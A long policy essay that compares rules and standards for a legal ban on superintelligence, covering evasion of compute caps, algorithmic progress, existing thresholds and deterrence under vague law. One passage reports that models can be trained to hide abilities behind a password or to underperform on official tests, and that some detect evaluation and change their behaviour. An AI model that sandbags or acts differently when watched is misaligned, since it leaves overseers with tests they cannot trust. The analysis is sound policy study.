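The companies in Hernandez's tax example work around detailed rules, and several countries have added a general standard to stop such schemes. The UK's version dates from 2013. It is called the "general anti-abuse rule", but it is a standard that applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it, and the penalty is 60% of the tax at stake. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel found that a company's scheme to reward employees with gold was not a reasonable course of action.

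American courts have long disregarded transactions that have no real purpose except to reduce tax. Congress wrote this doctrine into the tax code in 2010 and attached a penalty of 20%, which rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. A taxpayer cannot escape the penalty by showing that it made an honest mistake. The higher rate gives taxpayers a reason to disclose schemes they suspect might fail. A ban could similarly punish developers more severely if they did not disclose the method they used to stay under a cap.

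These standards work best against artificial schemes. They are much less effective against the multinationals in Hernandez's example, whose arrangements often rely on international tax rules that governments agreed to. Under the British guidance, using those rules is not in itself abusive. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015, although many of the countries involved had anti-avoidance standards. Such a standard is therefore a poor substitute for fixing a bad rule. If a ban expressly permitted heavy inference, a court would be reluctant to punish a company for using a lot of it.

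Scher and colleagues back their numerical limits with a similar provision, a promise not to engage in activities that "materially advance toward ASI". A government could break this promise while respecting every threshold if it let a laboratory reach the same result by a method the limits don't count. This would not trigger the presumption about intent, though, because the government would have broken no training limit.

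### How companies can game a standard

A company can also game a standard by influencing the official who will apply it. In the model by Kotowski and colleagues, the regulator watches what firms do before setting a requirement, and wants to require a safeguard only if it is worth more to society than it costs. A firm large enough to affect the decision can make the safeguard look too expensive by not adopting it at the start.

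Suppose a safeguard is worth $10bn to society and costs a developer $4bn to build into a new model, but $12bn to add afterwards. Under a rule announced in advance, the developer spends the $4bn and society gains $6bn overall. Under a standard, the developer can leave the safeguard out, knowing that by the time the regulator decides, requiring it would cost $12bn for a benefit of $10bn. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits will not insist on the safeguard then, even if they know it would have cost only $4bn at the start.

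The result is different when there are many firms and none is large. No single firm can then affect the requirement by holding back, so firms' behaviour is a better guide to their real costs. Kotowski and colleagues find that a standard can do better than a rule in this case, especially if costs are very uncertain and firms can adjust cheaply. Frontier AI looks more like a market with a few large firms. A developer that had spent billions on a model that millions of customers relied on would have a strong argument against any official who wanted it deleted.

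A regulator convinced that the model could destroy humanity would order its deletion almost regardless of the consequences, so the strategy should fail in the clearest cases. It is more likely to work when the danger is disputed, and the developer has most of the evidence about how dangerous its model is.

Developers can also influence the test results. They could stop training a model just before it reached a threshold, choose the version with the lowest score, or train it to do badly on the official test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, using software that recognised when a car was being tested in a laboratory and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers noticed the difference when they measured emissions on ordinary journeys.

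A similar check would be less reliable for AI. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability until the user types a password, and a tester without the password might never discover the ability. Some recent models can also detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even an honest developer could submit misleading results.

False test results can defeat a rule based on a test score as easily as they can defeat a standard. But a court applying a standard can also consider other evidence, such as emails between engineers or what the model did for its users. A pure compute cap doesn't depend on test results, and a model cannot change how many operations its developer used to train it. The developer could still falsify its records, but inspectors could compare them with the number of chips it owns and the electricity those chips use.

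### Where each form holds up better

A rule prevents evasion better than a standard when developers can only go up to the limit, but worse when they can get around it. A low compute cap works well against developers who train as much as the law allows. It works less well against those who replace training with distillation or heavy inference, and each new counting provision covers only a method that somebody has already described. A broad standard could also cover methods that nobody has described yet. The more easily developers can switch between methods, the more a ban needs such a standard, just as drug laws needed one.

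Drug and tax authorities, however, can tolerate losing the first case. When a new drug appears, they can seize it, prosecute the seller and discourage the next one. A standard against evasion of a ban on superintelligence would have to work before anyone had used a new method successfully. Officials could use a whitelist, or require developers to disclose new methods before using them, with heavier penalties for those who don't. Both depend on officials knowing about the project. Large companies would find it hard to hide a project, but they are also best able to influence how a regulator applies a standard. For them, a fixed cap backed by a standard should therefore be harder to evade than either alone.

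Small teams are a different problem. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, only six people developed Orca, a model that learned from the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. If a group that small could build something dangerous in secret, a broader definition would make its work illegal but no easier to find. A limit on unmonitored chips would at least restrict what the group could do, unless its method needed very few chips.

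## Whether the ban would keep up with new methods

A compute cap can weaken even if nobody tries to evade it. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so a developer who obeys a cap of 10^24 operations can build a more capable model each year. A speed limit doesn't weaken in this way, because a car travelling at 55 miles an hour hits a pedestrian as hard in one decade as in the next.

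### How fast the compute requirement is falling

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the speed of this change. It combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. It assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where k measures how much capability extra compute adds and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises, a model needs less compute to reach the same C.

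The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six. This figure is very uncertain. The third Llama generation alone implies a factor of about 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

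On the same scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms would add about 0.3 points a year even if compute stayed fixed. Freezing compute while research continued would therefore slow progress by a little under half.

Anthropic has since published evidence that frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The total includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models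 could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". The disclosure doesn't measure the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, but it shows that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss frontier models.

### What happens to a cap of 10^24

If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations in December 2026 would need only 10^24, MIRI's cap, by the middle of 2029, about 2.6 years later (ln 100 / ln 6). To stay as strict as it was at the start, the cap would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. During the third year it would drop below 10^22, the level under which the draft treaty requires no approval.

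The cap may already permit more than it did when MIRI's team chose it. Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, and if the sixfold estimate is right, a year later 10^24 operations could do what had taken 6 × 10^24. That is more than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both of which the draft describes as near the frontier. The team expected some erosion before any treaty began.

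Even a much lower cap would keep the ban effective for only a few more years. Suppose the danger begins at 10^26 operations with the methods available when the ban starts. A cap of 10^24 is 100 times lower, and better methods would close that gap in 2.6 years. Lowering the cap to 10^22 makes the gap 100 times larger but adds only another 2.6 years.

### Whether the trend would continue under a ban

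These calculations depend on two doubtful assumptions: that efficiency improves as fast below the cap as it has at the frontier, and that it keeps improving even though the ban restricts research.

Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing innovations from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. At small scale, they could account for a factor of less than 100. At larger scales, most of the gain they could reconstruct came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

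A 100-fold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, new methods would take eleven years to weaken a cap of 10^24 operations as much as the sixfold estimate implies they would in 2.6 years. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and a run of 10^24 operations can train a model with many billions. The slower rate may apply to a hobbyist's computer but not to a laboratory working just under the cap.

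Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what happens to measured progress when compute stops growing. He is writing about AI that improves its own software, but a cap would also stop compute from growing. In his invented example, a new technique saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations and three-quarters at 10^25. A company that discovers it and then trains a much larger model will record a big gain, but part of that gain depends on the larger scale. He suggests testing new algorithms at the old scale, and guesses that this would only slightly lower the measured gains of companies that measure progress every few months. If so, the sixfold figure might be somewhat too high under a cap, but not wildly so.

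The effect of restricting research is harder to estimate. If the restrictions worked perfectly, the cap would erode only through gains that developers could still make with published methods. If they failed, or if a government dropped them to get a treaty signed, the old trend might continue or speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The past trend was not steady either, as the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

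The table shows the same calculation at four rates: the small-scale result, the threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues use, and the central and highest figures from Ho and colleagues.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years for 10^26 to become 10^24 | Equally strict cap after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
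| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^18 |

Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at their threefold rate. Officials would have some warning of a steady decline, but they might have none of a single discovery that large, particularly if the laboratory that made it kept it secret.

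An entirely different method could make the count of operations irrelevant. For example, a system that improved by keeping written notes on what it had learned, without changing its parameters, would not be training under the draft's definition. Scher and colleagues concede that methods other than deep learning, the technique behind current models, would probably need far less compute, and that their agreement would fail if one of those methods succeeded.

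### Thresholds already in law

No ban is in force, but several AI laws set a compute threshold, and these laws show how quickly legislators and officials can change such a threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | The state legislature |

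The European procedure is the fastest of these. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, including in response to algorithmic improvements. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. At sixfold a year, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six, in addition to any fall while the Commission prepared the change. The Commission does not appear to have used this power. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so it can deal with one worrying system without first changing the threshold.

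California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Only the legislature can act on the advice, and a new Californian statute normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year. If the department recommended a lower threshold on the first deadline, developers would probably not have to follow it until 2028. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

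Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York's legislators replaced its test based on training cost with one based on the developer's revenue, but they did not change the 10^26 figure. For a while, the federal government had a faster way to change its threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 and required the Commerce Department to update it regularly. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept that number, and President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final.

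Nobody seems to have lowered any of these thresholds, though at least one company has asked for a lower one. Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and IT之家 reports that it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside the regulations. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the request more credible.

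David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a draft bill by Anthropic with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, ordinary start-ups will train models that only the largest companies could afford when the bill was written.

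Both complaints can be right, because each fits a law with a different purpose. A law meant to regulate only the most advanced companies may need a threshold that rises as the industry grows, while a ban meant to keep everyone below a certain level of danger needs one that falls. Under the AI Act, the threshold should reflect "the state of the art", which could justify raising or lowering it. If drafters copied that clause into a ban, developers would have a credible argument for raising the threshold every time the most advanced models improved.

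### Measuring something other than compute

Officials could also change what they measure. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise lawmakers to make it possible to replace a metric as well as update its value.

The leading alternative in late 2026 is pretraining loss, a model's average error at predicting text, measured after the first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. They were discussing voluntary limits, but a ban could use the same measure. Loss reflects the result of pretraining, so a better algorithm lowers it even when the number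 of operations stays the same.

A limit based on pretraining loss would miss capabilities gained after pretraining. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough.

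A limit on loss might also take effect too early. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen between four and ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous few years, while measures of capability showed no equivalent acceleration. A limit chosen in 2025 could have stopped development much sooner than its drafters intended. Kaplan also worries that developers under such a limit would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might make their models less safe. Anthropic would rather combine several kinds of evidence, including tests of the finished model and the share of AI development that AI itself does. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. Weighing this evidence takes judgement, so Anthropic's proposal is closer to a standard than to a rule.

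### Whether a standard would age better

A standard covers a new method from the day somebody invents it. If a laboratory built a dangerous system using a method that the draft treaty doesn't define as training, the treaty's numerical limits would not apply, but the danger-based definition in S. 5493 or the UK bill would apply without amendment.

Past decisions under a standard may also outlast a compute cap. Suppose a court holds that a model able to break into 31 of 100 test machines is too dangerous. That ruling would not depend on how the developer trained the model, so it would still be useful after the compute needed to train such a model had fallen a hundredfold. It would lose its value only when the test machines no longer resembled real ones.

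The tests are the weak point because, as Ho and colleagues note, models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months. A perfect score then shows that a model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better it is. This matters particularly for a ban, because officials need evidence that a model is *not* capable of something. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies, which justify releasing models by pointing to upper limits on their abilities, may soon be unable to establish those limits. It suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. That would let tests measure somewhat higher levels of ability, but mainly in subjects like mathematics, where an examiner can recognise a correct answer without having known it beforehand.

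Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role that governance plans give them. METR, which runs such evaluations, says the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If the tests fall behind, a standard can become as outdated in practice as an old numerical threshold, even though its wording still applies.

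Court decisions also take time. If a case lasts two years, the compute needed to reproduce the model at issue falls by a factor of 36 at the sixfold annual rate. By the time the court ruled the model illegal, many more developers could afford to build it, though the ruling would apply to all of them.

### Keeping the number up to date

Drafters who prefer a number could write a falling cap into the law, for example 10^24 operations in the first year and a sixth of the previous year's figure each year after that. This would still be a rule, and companies could plan their chip purchases around it. No official would have to act, so nobody could delay the reduction by lobbying.

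It is hard to choose how fast the cap should fall. If the ban on research held real gains to 1.5-fold a year, a cap that fell sixfold a year would be 64 times stricter than necessary after three years. If real gains were 20-fold a year, the same cap would be about 37 times too lenient by then.

The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to shrink as well. Sixteen H100 chips need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. To keep a falling cap as hard to break in secret, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to two or three after the first year and to fewer than one after the second. Even if the cap fell only threefold a year, the limit would drop below one chip during the third year. Scher and colleagues worry that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those, or should. A schedule can therefore keep lowering the cap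 to match new methods after inspectors can no longer enforce it. This is the strongest argument for restricting research, which Scher and colleagues would otherwise prefer to avoid.

An agency can respond to evidence instead of a forecast. It could lower the cap after a discovery like the transformer and leave it alone in a year when little changed. The UK bill's six-monthly review of ministers' risk assessment is a step in this direction. But an agency has to notice the change first. In tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method usually took two or three months to detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. When there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. That is good enough to prompt an investigation but would be a poor trigger for automatically lowering the cap.

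The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, set a schedule that governments could revise. Industrialised countries first agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The treaty lets a large majority of members tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without every country having to ratify the change. But the ozone negotiators had an easier task in one respect than negotiators of a superintelligence ban would, because a tonne of a given chemical does the same damage every year.

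An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a compute cap, but what happens if they fail to agree matters more than the date. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If a compute cap lapsed this way, there could be no limit just when a given amount of compute had become most dangerous. Drafters could avoid this by making the cap drop on the expiry date unless legislators voted to keep it unchanged.

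MIRI's draft has the opposite default, since an emergency reduction lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Letting the reduction stand until both agreed to reverse it would be safer. But it would also let the head of the technical body tighten the limits on two rival powers indefinitely with the support of only one, and neither government would likely sign that.

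## How much permitted work each form would deter

Lowering a compute cap every year would account for better methods, but it would also forbid more harmless projects. A university might plan a weather model that complies with the current cap, then find that the cap has fallen too low for the model before the university can raise the money to train it. Rules cause this kind of loss whenever they prohibit harmless work.

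Under a standard, a court might eventually permit every harmless project, but developers don't know that when they decide whether to start, and some will give up legal work. This loss is harder to see than the loss under a cap, where officials can count the applications they refuse and the companies that miss out will complain. A professor who drops an idea because the university's lawyer is nervous leaves no record, so lawmakers are likely to underestimate how much legal work a standard deters.

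The comparison between the two losses depends on the value of the projects as well as their number. Suppose developers propose 1,000 harmless projects a year. A cap forbids the 20 largest, worth $50m each, while a standard forbids none but deters 100 others, worth $1m each. The cap stops fewer projects but costs society $1bn, compared with $100m for the standard.

### When uncertainty makes people cautious or bold

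Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, found that moderate uncertainty about a legal limit tends to make people stop short of it, but great uncertainty can make them exceed it.

An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell 1985), gives the mathematics and the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks that can set fire to nearby fields. The railway doesn't know how much prevention a court will consider reasonable. If it spends too little, the court may still let it off, which tempts it to spend less. But spending more lowers the chance that it will have to pay for any fire at all, which tempts it to spend more than the law requires. Either temptation can be stronger, even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

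If the penalty is a fixed amount K, a company that goes as far as x expects to gain B(x) − K × F(x), where B(x) is its benefit and F(x) is the probability that the court will set the limit below x. The company gains by going further as long as the next step adds more to B than to K × F.

Suppose a developer gains 1 for each unit of capability it adds to a model, from 0 to 100, and incurs a penalty of 100 if the model turns out to exceed the legal limit. The developer's belief about where the limit lies follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 60. The standard deviation measures how unsure the developer is, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of 60. The table shows where the developer would stop under this penalty and under one ten times larger.

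| Standard deviation | Stops at (penalty 100) | Stops at (penalty 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known limit) | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 |
| 10 | 43 | 33 |
| 30 | 37 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 |

If the developer knows the limit, it stops at 60, because going further would gain it at most 40 and bring a penalty of 100. If it is uncertain about the limit, with a standard deviation of 5, it stops at about 50. Beyond that point, one more unit of capability raises the chance of the penalty by at least one percentage point, and the expected loss outweighs the unit's value. The developer therefore gives up about ten units of capability that a court would probably have allowed.

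With a standard deviation of 50, an extra unit never adds more than 0.8 of a percentage point to the risk. Each unit is therefore worth adding, and the developer goes to 100, even though it expects a 79% chance of paying the penalty. The shift is sudden, since the developer stops at about 40 when the standard deviation is 33 but goes to 100 when it is 35. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, which would make the jump less abrupt.

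Raising the penalty deters little lawful work if the law is clear, but a great deal if it is vague. With a standard deviation of 5, a tenfold increase moves the developer only from 50 to 45. With a standard deviation of 50, the same increase moves it from 100 to zero. That drop happens almost all at once, since a penalty of 120 leaves the developer at 100 and a penalty of 130 makes it abandon the project, assuming that doing nothing is always legal.

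The same arithmetic helps explain why large companies often ask for clearer law. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that sophisticated corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. With a standard deviation of 30 and a penalty of 100, the developer stops at 37 and still runs a 22% risk of paying the penalty, so it expects to gain only about 15. It would be better off with a clear limit of 20.

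### How people misjudge uncertain law

The calculation assumes that developers judge their chances correctly and care only about the average result. If they dislike risk, they stop even earlier, as Calfee and Craswell show. Other habits of mind could lead them to stop later. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin 2000) adds several findings from psychology to the economic comparison of rules and standards.

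The self-serving bias is the tendency to read ambiguous information in one's own favour. Drivers, for example, tend to think their own speed is reasonable. In one set of experiments, people read the facts of a lawsuit and played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and each side thought the same facts favoured it. Korobkin infers that people who face a standard will break it more often than economists expect, and will be scared away from lawful work less often.

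He doesn't know whether this bias is stronger than the dislike of risk, and it probably varies from person to person. A founder who has spent years on a model has a strong motive to believe that a court would find it safe. A university lawyer who reviews a similar project gets no credit if it succeeds and some of the blame if it leads to a prosecution. If people differ in this way, a vague ban would deter the university more than the founder, even though the founder's project is more likely to be dangerous.

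Judges and jurors are also prone to hindsight bias. People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and even experienced decision-makers find this difficult to avoid. A jury that knows a model learned to break into 31 machines may think its developer should have foreseen it. Developers who expect juries to reason this way will be more cautious than lawmakers intended. But if the case comes to court before any disaster, the jurors will also know that nothing terrible happened, which could make them too lenient about a risk that was real.

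Korobkin suggests that standards work better when they refer to a known practice than when they require people to weigh costs and benefits. A developer can find out what other laboratories do before training a model, and a jury can hear evidence about it. But a test based on industry practice might fail under a ban on superintelligence, because it would protect every leading company if they all took the same risk.

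A rule avoids most of these errors, but it can change what people think is acceptable. Korobkin imagines a 100-decibel limit on noise at night. Selfish neighbours will play music at 99 decibels, and considerate ones may start doing the same because they take the limit as approval. Similarly, a cautious laboratory that would have stopped well below a compute cap might treat the cap as an official judgement that everything under it is safe.

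### What the penalties in the two bills would do

On the example's scale, the penalties in the American and British bills are far above 100 for most individuals. Few engineers would risk 20 years in prison under S. 5493, or life under the UK bill, for one project. For companies, the size of the penalty depends on what else they have to lose.

According to MeriTalk, the American bill's "corporate death penalty" would cancel a company's charter and permanently stop it from doing business. A large company that also sells phones and advertising could lose those businesses over a single AI model. A start-up with one product would lose little more than the project, a penalty of about 100 in the example. If the law were vague enough, the large company would avoid the project and the start-up would go ahead, unless its founders were afraid of prison.

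In Britain, by contrast, a company with a turnover of £50bn could pay a fine of at most £5bn for the main offence, and it might expect to earn much more than that from a far more capable model. The threat of prison and of the model's destruction would probably deter it more than the fine.

Dissolution is also the same penalty for a slight violation as for a flagrant one. Calfee and Craswell find that much of the excess caution comes from the size of the penalty for a slight violation. If the penalty starts at zero and rises with the extra harm, people no longer have a reason to do less than the law permits, and only the temptation to exceed the limit remains. The draft ControlAI published moves slightly in this direction. It would require a sentencing court to consider the offender's role, seniority, cooperation and efforts to limit the risk, and would let the court add a daily fine for as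 long as the offence continued. Drafters who fear superintelligence might still prefer a heavy penalty for slight violations, since too much caution is less dangerous than too little.

The British draft could also make lawful projects difficult to staff. It treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to an employer's offence as having committed the offence too. Their only defence is to show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer would therefore have to check whether the company's lawyers were right, and might prefer to work on something else.

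Because both bills punish recklessness, developers have to predict both where a court will draw the line and whether it will think a reasonable developer would have taken the risk of crossing it. This should encourage extra precautions, because each one makes a conviction less likely. But under the British draft, a court would give no credit for precautions meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence after someone has built one, so a developer that wanted to reduce its legal risk would spend money on filtering training data rather than on better ways to contain a dangerous model.

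### Three harmless projects

The first project is a model that designs proteins for medicines. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, just above the main limit in the MIRI draft treaty. A laboratory's lawyers could tell it on the first day that the treaty would let it go on using ESM3, but that to train a successor from scratch it would have to either get an exemption or cut the training computation by about 7% and apply for ordinary approval.

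Under S. 5493, whether a model is permitted would not depend on its size alone. One of the precursor traits is helping to design biological weapons, and a model that can redesign a useful protein may also be able to redesign a toxin. The laboratory would have to guess how much help would count. The British draft is narrower, because it covers only a system that can design dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. A model that suggests proteins for scientists to assess and make should fall outside it, but an AI agent that runs the whole project might be covered. The laboratory might also have to filter its training data. EvolutionaryScale did this voluntarily for the open version of ESM3, removing viral sequences and others from a government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

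The second project is a safety test in which an independent team puts a company's model on an isolated network to find out whether it can hack into the other machines. The numerical limits in the MIRI draft would not apply, because the team isn't training anything. Under S. 5493, a team that kept its own copy might be guilty of possessing a banned system as soon as the model succeeded, unless the new department had authorised the work.

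Under the British draft, measuring a model's hacking ability is legal but improving it is not. A model that fails a hacking test may need only some extra training to pass, so careful testers sometimes train a copy to hack as well as it can, to see what someone who stole the model could do with it. This training would deliberately improve a precursor skill, which the draft forbids whatever the purpose. The draft's main prohibitions also bind the Crown, so the government's own AI Security Institute would have no general exemption.

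American computer crime law has caused similar worries among security researchers. In May 2022 the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute good-faith security research under that law. The department enforcing S. 5493 could make a similar promise to safety testers, though a later administration could withdraw it.

In the third project, a start-up tunes a spam filter with software that trains 2,000 small versions with different settings and keeps the best. If each takes 10^17 operations, the total is 2 × 10^20, a fiftieth of the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval. The draft's restrictions on research would matter only if the start-up had found a much better way to train AI in general.

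S. 5493 has no minimum size for its precursors. The tuning software automates part of AI development, so the start-up would have to rely on a court reading "automate" narrowly. The British draft has no minimum size for automated research either, and it sets the same maximum penalty for it as for the main offence. But the research is legal if a person approves each stage in advance. An engineer who writes down the settings to try before starting the software should be safe, but one who lets an AI agent invent new designs overnight might not be.

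| Project | MIRI draft | S. 5493 | UK draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model | Approval up to 10^24 operations, exemption above | In doubt at any size | Probably legal if scientists direct the work |
| Safety test of hacking | Legal if it involves no training | In doubt without authorisation | Legal to measure the skill, illegal to improve it |
| Automated tuning of a spam filter | Legal | In doubt | Legal if a person approves each stage |

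The compute cap does well here partly because two of the projects need very little computation. It would be much harsher than the British draft on a company that wanted to train a protein model ten times larger than ESM3. That company would at least know whether the training was legal, whereas S. 5493 would leave the legality of all three projects uncertain, however small they were.

### The constitutional limit on vague crimes

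American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too unclear, holding it "void for vagueness". They read the constitutional guarantee of due process to mean that a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and must not let police, prosecutors and judges enforce it as they please.

In *Johnson v. United States*, the repeat-offender case discussed earlier, prosecutors argued that possessing a short-barrelled shotgun was risky enough to count as a violent felony. Judges had to decide this by imagining a typical version of the crime, and the law did not say how much risk was enough. The Supreme Court held that these two faults together made the clause void, even though it clearly covered some crimes.

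The phrase "could lead to" in S. 5493 arguably has both faults, while "greatly accelerate" has only the second, since a jury could look at what a real model had done. The traits listed in the bill would therefore probably survive even if the general phrase above them did not. A court could also narrow the law instead of striking it down, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) when it limited a vague fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks.

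A mental-state requirement, meaning proof of what the defendant knew or intended, can also help a vague law survive in court. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a local law that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the law, noting that an intent requirement can make up for some vagueness because it protects people who did not realise what they were doing. The Court also expected businesses to read the rules that apply to them and to ask officials when in doubt, so a company that could get an answer from the new AI department would have a weaker complaint about vagueness.

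How much a mental-state requirement narrows a crime depends on what the defendant has to know. If prosecutors had to prove that a developer knew its model could break into networks, an honest developer who had tested for this and found nothing would be safe. If they had to prove only that the developer recklessly ignored a risk that some trait "could lead to" superintelligence, the requirement would do little to narrow the crime, because the jury would be judging whether it was unreasonable to take a risk that nobody knows how to estimate.

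The doctrine does little for work that people have already abandoned. A court usually considers the question only after prosecutors charge somebody, or when a company can show that it faces a credible threat of prosecution. By then other developers may have avoided the whole area for years. British courts have even less power, because they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can read it narrowly, or declare it incompatible with human rights and leave Parliament to decide how to respond.

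### When frightening people away is worth the cost

Supporters of a ban can reply that wide deterrence is a benefit. Sanders calls AI "an existential threat to humanity", as Reason reports. If he is right, losing some protein models and spam filters matters little compared with keeping everyone well away from the danger.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely the abandoned projects were to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the figure used earlier, deterring a project worth $30m is worthwhile whenever projects of that kind have more than a three-in-a-million chance of causing one. Many people would put the chance higher than that for a frontier training run, though hardly anyone would for a spam filter. A higher estimate of the harm would lower the break-even chance, but would also make it more important to deter the right people.

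Vague law has the least effect on developers with the most to gain. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 30 and a penalty of 100, a developer who gains 1 per unit stops at 37, while one who gains 2 per unit goes all the way to 100. A penalty of 1,000 would stop both, but only if they believed they would have to pay it. If they thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that any court could punish them, it would affect them no more than a penalty of 100.

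Some of the work that a vague ban deters would have reduced the danger, unlike building a spam filter. If nobody tests whether a model can hack, for example, people may go on using a dangerous model because they don't know what it can do. An exemption for licensed testers would solve most of this problem and would be easier to write than a better definition of superintelligence.

The length of the ban matters too, because more permitted work is lost each year it lasts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. A pause would deter less work, but it protects people only if researchers learn to control superintelligence before it ends.

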